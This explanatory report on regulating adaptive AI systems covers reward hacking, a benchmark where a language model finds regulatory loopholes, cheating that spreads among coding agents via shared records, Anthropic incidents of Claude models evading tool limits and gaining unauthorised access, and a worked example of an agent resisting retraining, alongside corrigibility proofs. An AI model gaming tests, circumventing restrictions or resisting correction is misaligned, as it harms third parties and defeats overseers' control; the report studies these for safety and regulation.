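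The assumption about the firm's preferences can fail because the firm is too cautious. A company so afraid of lawsuits that it weighs every harm at ten times the city's figure would never sell a robot, and the city would get no benefit. A cap can't make such a firm sell, so the city might need the subsidy that the theorem rules out.

Irreversibility is plausible for published knowledge or software that anyone can copy, but less so for a fleet the operator can park overnight. If the city could remove every robot after a bad winter, selling 4,000 at once would yield an average of 0.8 instead of −3.2. Starting small would still be better, at 2.6, but the cap would matter much less.

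Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also show that their results can account for time spent making the technology safer, which is a second reason to go slowly. Anthropic's 14-day wait before building on a new model is also a speed limit, but it is fixed and the company set it for itself.

### How the two models compare

| | *CENTRY* | Adaptive speed limit |
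|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must know | How each component affects behaviour, and what each intervention does | The likely benefits and harms at each scale, and how probable they are |
| What it must observe | Every input and action | The scale reached, plus its own evidence on safety |
| What it can change | Data, hardware or model | The maximum scale at each date |
| What it assumes about the firm | It permits the interventions | It knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener on risk |
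| How it can fail | It blames the wrong component, underestimates the risk or has no adequate intervention | It starts from wrong beliefs, can't enforce the cap or allows harm below it |

The speed limit requires much less insight into the system, and the firm can't loosen it by hiding what it knows. But the limit restricts every robot even if the only fault is an outdated map, whereas the approach in *CENTRY* might replace the map and leave the fleet alone. The limit seems the better starting point for a regulator who can't yet tell faults apart. Monitoring of the kind *CENTRY* describes could then provide the evidence for raising it.

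The cap also has to apply to the right quantity. A company limited to 1,000 robots could run them day and night, and pedestrians would meet as many robots as if the fleet had doubled. A cap on weekly trips would be harder to evade, but the city would then depend on the company's trip records.

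## How learning and intervention distort the feedback

Even complete and timely feedback can mislead a regulator, because the agent's learning and the regulator's own actions change what the feedback means. Suppose a city caps the number of delivery robots and wants evidence of safety before it raises the cap. Incident reports may fall because the robots drive more carefully, but they may also fall because the robots have learned to favour streets where people seldom complain, or because a filter stops dangerous trips before anyone can see how they would have ended.

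### When a measure becomes a target

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Machine learning researchers usually call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats its purpose.

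Suppose robots cause 1 incident per 100 trips in one district, where people report 90% of incidents, and 2 per 100 in another, where people report 30%. The reported rates are then 0.9 and 0.6 per 100 trips. A robot trained to lower reported incidents will move its trips to the second district. For those trips, reported incidents fall by a third and actual incidents double, even though the robot has no representation of deception.

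Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when optimising such a stand-in, or proxy, leaves people worse off. In their example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Write these as $s_1$ to $s_4$. The true value and the limit on resources are

$$U = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4, \qquad s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + s_4^2 \leq 100.$$

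The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with a low level of both and a high level of the other two, and training then shifts resources toward what it rewards:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

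The proxy rises throughout the table. The true value also rises at first, so the early results would look reassuring, but it then falls below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources for something that earns reward. They also prove that the true value eventually falls below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough and that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition roughly holds when each further gain in an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it takes.

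Regular correction can prevent the loss. If revenue and engagement each rise by 1 a month, the true value peaks after four months and bottoms out after about six. A regulator who reviews the system monthly can stop it at the peak, but one who reviews it yearly won't see it until the value has already bottomed out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep improving the outcome by always rewarding the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This works if the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. The person must also be able to observe all four attributes, including the ones that were too hard to measure.

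*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how often training an agent on a proxy reward ends up lowering the true reward. In 30,400 tests with small simulated environments and randomly chosen rewards, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3% of the time. The paper explains this geometrically. If each policy is a point recording how often the agent takes each action in each state, total reward is a linear function of that point. Training moves the point in the direction that increases the proxy until it reaches the edge of what is possible, then moves it along the edge, which may reduce the true reward. Stopping early enough prevented the fall in every test, but sacrificed an average of 10–44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, which a regulator would have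 to estimate.

A perfectly safe proxy reward is almost impossible to find. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. For a robot that cleans three equally important rooms, rewarding it for the attic and bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone isn't, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Once the robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that score all policies equally or rank them exactly as the true reward does. The definition is demanding because a proxy fails it if any harmful policy change exists, even one that training may never find.

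The size of the errors matters too. Suppose an operator scores thousands of software versions and picks the best. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if true quality and measurement error both follow bell curves, and quality varies more, the top scorers are in fact better. If the two are unrelated and quality has four times the variance of error, about 80% of an extreme score reflects true quality. But if errors are occasionally enormous, as when a faulty sensor hides nearly every incident, the top score mostly reflects the error. In one of the paper's examples, large errors go together with poor quality, and true quality falls toward its minimum as the score rises.

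More capable agents search further into these extremes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that an agent with limited abilities can improve on the present by following a rough proxy, but a sufficiently capable agent does worse following that proxy than it would with no information about the goal. A proxy that worked for one agent therefore needs retesting on a more capable one.

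### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Regulations resemble reward functions in that they set measurable conditions, thresholds and exceptions, and leave part of their purpose unstated. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model trained to score well under a set of rules will find the gaps in them. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed, with the amendments removed to see whether the model would rediscover the loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those into invented worlds.

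The model, Qwen3-30B, received the rules and the scoring method and wrote plans in plain language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, converted each plan into actions and calculated a score from fixed rules. The prompts contained no request for loopholes. When a plan exploited one, the system added a rule against it, and training continued under the amended rules.

In the historical systems, the trained model found the loopholes behind 61% of the real amendments, and 91% of the strategies it produced matched one. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but barely changed how many loopholes the model found, presumably because a penalty for breaking a rule has little effect on a plan that complies with it. The model often refused when the researchers asked it directly for loopholes, but almost never when the task was to maximise a score. When asked to review its own strategies,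 it flagged only 37% as exploitative.

When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the systems, scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating even as earlier ones were closed. Many of the added rules banned only the visible form of a strategy, so later plans followed the new wording but used the same mechanism.

Training explains less of this than the headline figure suggests. Sampling many plans from the untrained model, with the same budget, recovered 54% of the amendments. On the planted loopholes, training did no better than the best of the other search methods, and in the invented worlds it did worse (52% against 61%). The model may also have read about some of the historical loopholes, which are public knowledge, and the simulator has no courts, inspectors or reputational damage. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of a mechanism,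 which seems right. The results don't show how often deployed agents exploit real regulations, but they are a good reason not to count on a model's refusals to prevent it. Regulators could also run the same search on a draft rule and have experts check what it finds.

### Evidence that an intervention removes

When a regulator blocks an action, it can't observe whether the action would have caused harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer, which sees how people perform only if it hires them.

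More data doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose applicants would all repay. One in ten belongs to group A and the rest to group B. The bank's model has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, which can't go below zero. Increasing $\theta$ raises group A's scores and lowers group B's by the same amount, and the bank lends to anyone whose score is at least zero. With full information, the best setting is $\theta = 0$, and everyone gets a loan. But if the bank starts even slightly above zero, it lends only to group A, sees that all of them repay, and retrains. The best fit to the new data is the highest $\theta$ available. The bank then refuses nine-tenths of its applicants with as much confidence as its model allows, while every loan it makes is repaid.

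An operator who bans robots from the fast route during roadworks can get stuck in the same way, because records of trips on the slow route won't show that the roadworks have ended and the ban is no longer needed.

The falling incident count is also easy to misread. Suppose the robots would take the fast route on all 400 trips a week, causing about 16 incidents, and a filter diverts 350 of those trips to the slow route. The expected number of incidents drops to

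$$50 \times 0.04 + 350 \times 0.005 = 3.75,$$

which puts the fleet just within its limit of 1 per 100 trips. The robots' policy is exactly what it was. If the operator concludes that the robots have become safer and removes the filter, the 16 incidents a week return. Recording what the robots proposed, as well as what they did, would reveal this, because the filter would still be diverting 350 trips a week. If the number of diverted trips falls too, the robots may have learned safer habits, or they may have learned which dangerous trips the filter misses. Only checks on the trips it allowed can tell these apart.

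A successful intervention can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a medical prediction that prompts early treatment, which prevents the predicted disease. A monitor that trains on the outcome without a record of the treatment learns to classify such patients as not at risk. It then stops flagging them, so they miss early treatment and develop the disease.

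### Random audits and their cost

One remedy is to let a small random share of the blocked actions go ahead. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends sampling them at a known rate that doesn't depend on the monitor's scores. Randomizing only among the permitted actions doesn't help, because the blocked ones still never run.

Suppose the operator would bar 100 trips a week but lets five of them, one in 20, proceed as an audit. Counting each incident on those five trips as 20 gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of how many incidents all 100 would have caused. If barred trips would cause 1 incident per 100, the estimate is zero in about 19 of every 20 weeks and at least 20 in the remaining week.

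Ruling out a rate of 1 incident per 100 barred trips takes 299 clean trips, the same number as for any other trips. That is 60 weeks at five audits a week, or 15 weeks at 20 a week. If the barred trips actually cause 4 incidents per 100, running all 299 audits causes about 12 incidents at either speed. The harm depends on how many trips are audited, so auditing faster gets the operator an answer sooner without adding to the harm. Stopping early reduces it. The betting test for repeated monitoring would typically raise its alarm after about 116 of these trips, or four to five incidents.

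But without audits, the fleet may keep following an unnecessary ban, losing 4 units of reward on each diverted trip, or 400 a week. Audits are worthwhile when the possible harm is a scratched door, but not when it could be a death. In both cases, the risk falls on pedestrians who never agreed to it. For severe harms, the operator can test barred trips on a closed track or in a simulator instead.

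Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that needs no audits. It uses the true outcome where the regulator has one. Where the outcome is hidden, it uses a pessimistic estimate based on a range that must contain the true probability. The error is at most proportional to the share of hidden cases multiplied by the average width of that range. If a quarter of cases are hidden and their harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the product is 0.25. Narrowing the range to 0–10% reduces the product to 0.025. In simulated lending, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome visible. Evidence for the range still has to come from earlier cases, experiments or expert knowledge.

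### When agent and regulator adapt to each other

Suppose the operator closes the fast route after any week above 1 incident per 100 trips and reopens it after any week below. With the route open, the robots all take it and cause 4 incidents per 100 trips, so the operator closes it. The next week's rate is 0.5, so the operator reopens it. The fleet alternates forever and averages 2.25 incidents per 100 trips, more than twice the limit. Each decision suits the previous week's data and is wrong for the data it will produce. (A penalty weight can cycle against a policy in training for much the same reason.)

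Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory of such feedback. Let $\theta$ be the regulator's rule and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of cases that results from using it. A regulator who keeps refitting the rule to the latest data follows

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly a rule does on case $z$. A rule is stable if refitting it to the data it generates leaves it unchanged. Let $\varepsilon$ limit how far the data shift per unit of change in the rule, $\beta$ how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss, and let $\gamma$ be the loss's minimum curvature. Each refit then multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is 0.5, five refits remove at least 97% of the distance. At 1 or above,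 the process may never settle.

The operator's open-or-closed rule fails this test because a tiny change in the measured rate can move the whole fleet to another route. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice when decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold. A regulation loop with a risk threshold is one example.

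The regulator can restore stability by changing the rule in smaller steps. Suppose that when a rule is 1 unit too strict, the robots' response leads the regulator to choose one that is 1.2 units too lax, and that each later choice also reverses the error and makes it 1.2 times as large. The errors grow from 1 to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73. If the regulator moves only halfway to its new choice each time, the error is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1.2) = -0.1$ after one step and 0.01 after two.

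But this works only if the agent's behaviour settles while the rule stays put. An agent that is learning to exploit a loophole may exploit it more and more. Let $x$ be the amount of exploitation and $y$ the strength of the countermeasures, both measured from their resting levels, with

$$\dot{x} = x - 2y, \qquad \dot{y} = \tau\,(2x - 0.5y).$$

Exploitation reinforces itself, while countermeasures reduce it and rise and fall with it. Whether disturbances grow or shrink depends on the sign of $1 - 0.5\tau$, where $\tau$ is the regulator's speed relative to the agent's. The swings die out if the regulator is more than twice as fast as the agent, repeat forever if it is exactly twice as fast, and grow if it is slower than that. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves a general result of this kind for two learners with opposed goals. If one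 learns faster than the other by a large enough finite factor, they converge when they start near a suitable equilibrium.

Relative speed also determines which side has to anticipate the other. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of spammers who write emails to get past a filter. They tailor their emails to the filter if it stays the same for months, but if it retrains every few hours and they change tactics weekly, they do better to plan for its reaction. Zrnic and colleagues assume, among other things, that the two sides adapt at very different speeds. They prove that learning then leads to the equilibrium in which the slower side moves first, and that in one common type of classification problem, both sides prefer the outcome when the regulator is faster. A city council that meets monthly can't adapt faster than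 robots that learn after every trip, so it may have to leave quick corrections to software and change its own rules in small steps.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the only stable rule is also the worst one, so steady numbers may show only that the agent and regulator have adapted to each other, not that the system is doing well. The people affected adapt too. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2024) models users who move toward whichever service suits them while the services retrain on the users they have. In the outcomes that withstand small disturbances, each group of users ends up with a single service. That can be good for users, but each service's records then describe only the people who stayed.

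Making every agent more cautious can make a group of them less stable. Ganguly's *Geometry-Aware, Adaptive Risk for Agents* reports that cooperation between agents that learn together can break down once the noise from their learning passes a critical level. Training each agent to guard against an unpredictable partner makes this worse, because cooperation has more variable rewards and a cautious agent avoids it. Reducing the noise in the learning updates works better.

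### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from the regulator's own records. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. Many agents saw a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check.

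When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with an empty record, 33% did, largely because of a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. When an AI reviewer read the code instead, it approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated too. Some of those might have cheated anyway, since 33% did so when the record was empty. Vaid's explanation is that an accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it, while a rejected one still shows them the working code.

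After an honest teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no labels, compared with 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents without labels, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Clusters like this undermine monitors that treat each agent as independent, because one early cheat can lead to dozens by the next check.

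The experiments used released models and ordinary instructions, which makes them more relevant to deployed teams of agents than most toy models. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task involved a test that honest work couldn't pass, so they show how cheating can spread once it has started but provide little evidence of how often it starts. The effect also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and on a second problem none of 3,055 networked agents cheated. The models' weights never changed, so the agents were imitating material they could see. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% with an accepted cheat in the earlier work and 32%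 without one.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but the experiments didn't test this.

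## Making a revision take effect

A regulator can detect excessive risk, get a sensible correction made and still see the harm continue. In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, updated its software to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. The cars continued to pass stopped buses that winter, and almost a year after the update, federal investigators opened a review of whether it had worked.

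### The school-bus case

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus with its stop arm out, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm. Investigators had only this one report, but they thought similar incidents were very likely to have happened because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

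Waymo later described the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November.

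Meanwhile, cameras on Austin's school buses were recording more violations. Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and the district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The district reported another incident on 1 December, this time involving a bus that was loading, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025).

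On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The vehicles already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all before 17 November, and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company considered the update sufficient and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

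On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming bus that was picking up students. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

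On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement in the filing that "a majority" of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query will examine whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

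### What the counts can show

The fix could have worked well even though most incidents came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November, while the query came after roughly 36 further weeks of school. Suppose the fault caused 10 incidents a week and the update cut that to 3. There would be 90 incidents before the update and 108 after it, even though the update had prevented 70% of the incidents that would otherwise have followed.

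The Austin figures suggest an improvement of this kind. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and 23 by 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). That is four more in about six weeks of school, allowing for holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the expected number was nine, and if violations occur independently, the chance of four or fewer is about 5%. The update probably helped, although it did not solve the problem. The five violations after Waymo's letter are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because some cars were still running the old software until 17 November.

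If Waymo's statement about citations is complete, something improved again around March. At the winter rate, Austin alone would have had about 15 more illegal passes by November. Even if only two in five led to a citation, the chance of no citations would be well under 1%. Later software, better remote assistance, or less driving near schools may explain this. Citations also depend on police and cameras, so they can stop while violations continue.

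Distance driven is a poor denominator for these counts, since most of Waymo's two million miles a week were nowhere near a school bus. NHTSA investigators asked for a better one in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Twenty violations in 1,000 encounters would be alarming, but 20 in 100,000 might compare well with human drivers. The same figure would settle Waymo's claim to be better than people. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers in the district. Waymo's 19 are a tiny share of that total, but its cars may also be a tiny share of the traffic. NHTSA has kept its total count of incidents confidential.

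### A faulty policy or a faulty human check

The November update stopped the cars from putting the flow of traffic ahead of staying still for a school bus. It could have worked perfectly and still not have prevented the January incident, in which the car stopped, asked for help and followed a wrong answer. If $u$ is the chance that a car wrongly passes a stopped bus without asking, $a$ the chance that it asks, and $e$ the chance that the assistant wrongly lets it proceed, the chance of a violation is

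$$v = u + a\,e.$$

Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the cars wrongly pass 2 buses on their own and ask assistants about 100 others, and that the assistants get 3% of those wrong. That makes 5 violations. An update that eliminates the cars' own 2 errors leaves 3. But if the update also makes the cars ask about 200 buses instead of 100, the assistants' errors will cause 6 violations, more than the total before the update.

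A regulator that sees only the total could conclude that the new software drives worse. It needs a record of what the car detected, what it asked the remote assistant and what the assistant answered to tell the two faults apart. NHTSA requested video of any remote assistance and an account of each car's decisions. Even with those records, the blame may be shared, because Waymo could both train its assistants better and program the cars to stay put whenever their own sensors detect flashing red lights, whatever the assistant answers.

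Testing a fix in one place does not guarantee that it works elsewhere. Testimony to the Oregon Legislature quotes a school official who lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed the test. If the cars approached a bus every two minutes, the test would have covered 120 approaches, and even a perfect result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.5%. The test also took place in a car park, without the traffic that affects whether a car calculates that it is blocking a bus.

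### What delay costs

A simple estimate of the harm done before an effective revision arrives is

$$H = h\, r\, E\, D,$$

where $h$ is the average harm per incident, $r$ the number of incidents per encounter, $E$ the number of encounters per week and $D$ the delay in weeks. Halving the delay prevents as much harm as halving the incident rate. At Austin's 1.5 violations a week, the eight weeks from the first known event to the completed update would produce 12 violations.

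Exposure often grows during the delay. If it starts at $E_0$ and grows continuously at rate $g$ per week, the estimate becomes

$$H = h\, r\, E_0\, \frac{e^{gD} - 1}{g}.$$

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 vehicles. If exposure grew fivefold while a fault persisted, the fault would cause about 2.5 times as much total harm as it would with a constant fleet.

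Most of the delay in the Waymo case came after the company had changed the software:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First known event to decision to release a fix | 22 September to 30 October 2025 | 38 |
| Decision to completed update | 30 October to 17 November 2025 | 18 |
| Completed update to recall filing | 17 November to 10 December 2025 | 23 |
| Recall filing to formal review of the remedy | 10 December 2025 to 6 November 2026 | 331 |

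NHTSA's first investigation was open throughout the 331 days of the last stage, so the agency was gathering evidence. But a recall filing marks a fault as remedied, and the process did not require anyone to show within a few weeks that violations had stopped.

An operator can usually cut exposure to a fault faster than it can find the cause. In 2026, after a problem with how its cars drove around construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and addressed the causes, according to its later recall filing (Waymo, 2026). It began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Waymo lost business during the diagnosis, but few people were put at risk. In Austin, by contrast, it did not reduce exposure while it worked on the fault, so the delay put children at risk.

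### Models that worked around restrictions

Waymo could at least count on its cars to run the software it installed. A language-model agent may respond to a restriction by finding another way to the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
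- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. It judged the real-world impact minimal.

Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than some security incidents it had reported earlier, one of which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to look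 for relevant transcripts, because there were so many and Anthropic wanted to disclose incidents quickly. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, after it noticed a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

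Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after the October findings, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This reduces exposure immediately, as Waymo's freeway restriction did, but it does not change the models' tendency to look for workarounds. It also removes a source of evidence about how they behave on the live web.

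These models were trying to finish tasks, and nothing in the four categories suggests that they were resisting correction by Anthropic. But a revision can also interfere with a task, and an agent that can foresee a revision might treat it as another obstacle.

### Why an agent might resist revision

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 per trip on the fast route, has a discount factor of 0.99 per trip, and learns that its operator will retrain it to take the slow route, which gives 6 per trip. By its present reward, its future is worth $10/(1 - 0.99) = 1{,}000$ if nothing changes, 600 if the operator retrains it and 0 if the operator switches it off. The robot therefore gains from preventing the retraining if doing so reduces its discounted reward by less than 400. It only has to foresee the revision, judge it by its current goal and have some means of interfering, and it doesn't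 need to fear change or want to survive.

A robot that can only choose between two routes has no way to resist a revision, and nothing in the Waymo case suggests that the cars resisted their update. An agent has more opportunities to resist if it controls its own computing resources, writes code or advises the people who supervise it. Uncertainty about what people want can give an agent a reason to defer to them, as in the off-switch game, but that reason disappears as the agent becomes confident that it knows what they want.

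An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a 2015 definition with five requirements. The agent must shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to bring about its own shutdown, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi argues that no single reward function can secure all five in every environment where the agent can shut itself down, permanently replace its reward with a higher one, and earn reward in states that people consider catastrophic.

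The proposed design scores each decision on five separate parts:

| Part | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or shutting itself down |
| $U_2$, access to the switch | A penalty for changing the expected chance that the off-switch works |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| $U_4$, low impact | A penalty for changing what could be achieved under other goals, adapted from attainable utility preservation |
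| $U_5$, the task | Ordinary usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The agent maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, where the weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

Here $|c_{\min}|$, which is at most 1, is the size of the impact penalty for an irreversible action. With $B = 10$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.5$, weights of 300, 150, 120, 100 and 1 would be enough. By waiting for approval instead of acting alone, the agent gains 600 on deference. It could lose at most $240 + 100 + 20 = 360$ on truthfulness, impact and the task together, so no task is valuable enough to make it act alone.

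The main theorem states that, for a single decision, every optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and only then pursues the task. An agent rewarded mostly for waiting can be expected to wait, so the useful part is the calculation of how large the gaps between the weights have to be. Separating the parts doesn't by itself avoid the impossibility result, because the weighted sum is still a single number. The theorem avoids it partly by leaving out the action that replaces the reward, and Nayebi would build the five parts permanently into the agent.

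### Limits of the proof

An agent that always waits needs a person to approve everything it does. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer who shuts the agent down whenever its action would be worse than stopping. The testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands fell far short of this standard. The Waymo car in January also waited and asked, but the human check failed. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can accept every correction and still do harm.

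The theorem tolerates some error in the learned scores, but very little. With $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ for the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions, suitably scaled, the chance of a failure is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big).$$

The planning error is $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned score over all possible histories. If the agent's truth-checker classifies even one possible lie as true, and no other error offsets this, the score for that history is wrong by $2\alpha_3$. Since $\Delta_2$ is always smaller than $2\alpha_3$, the bound then exceeds 4 whatever the weights, and it gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

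The extension to many steps has a narrower range than it first appears. It requires each margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. The third margin, $|c_{\min}|\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$, is less than $\alpha_4$, while the conditions on the weights make $B_{\max}$ more than $4.5\,\alpha_4$. Together these require

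$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} < \frac{1}{9}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma < 0.1.$$

Such an agent discounts a reward to less than a tenth of its value after one step and less than a hundredth after two, so it already has little reason to resist shutdown. Larger gaps between the weights don't help, because they also increase $B_{\max}$. The design is therefore more convincing as a rule for single decisions than as a guarantee for agents that plan ahead.

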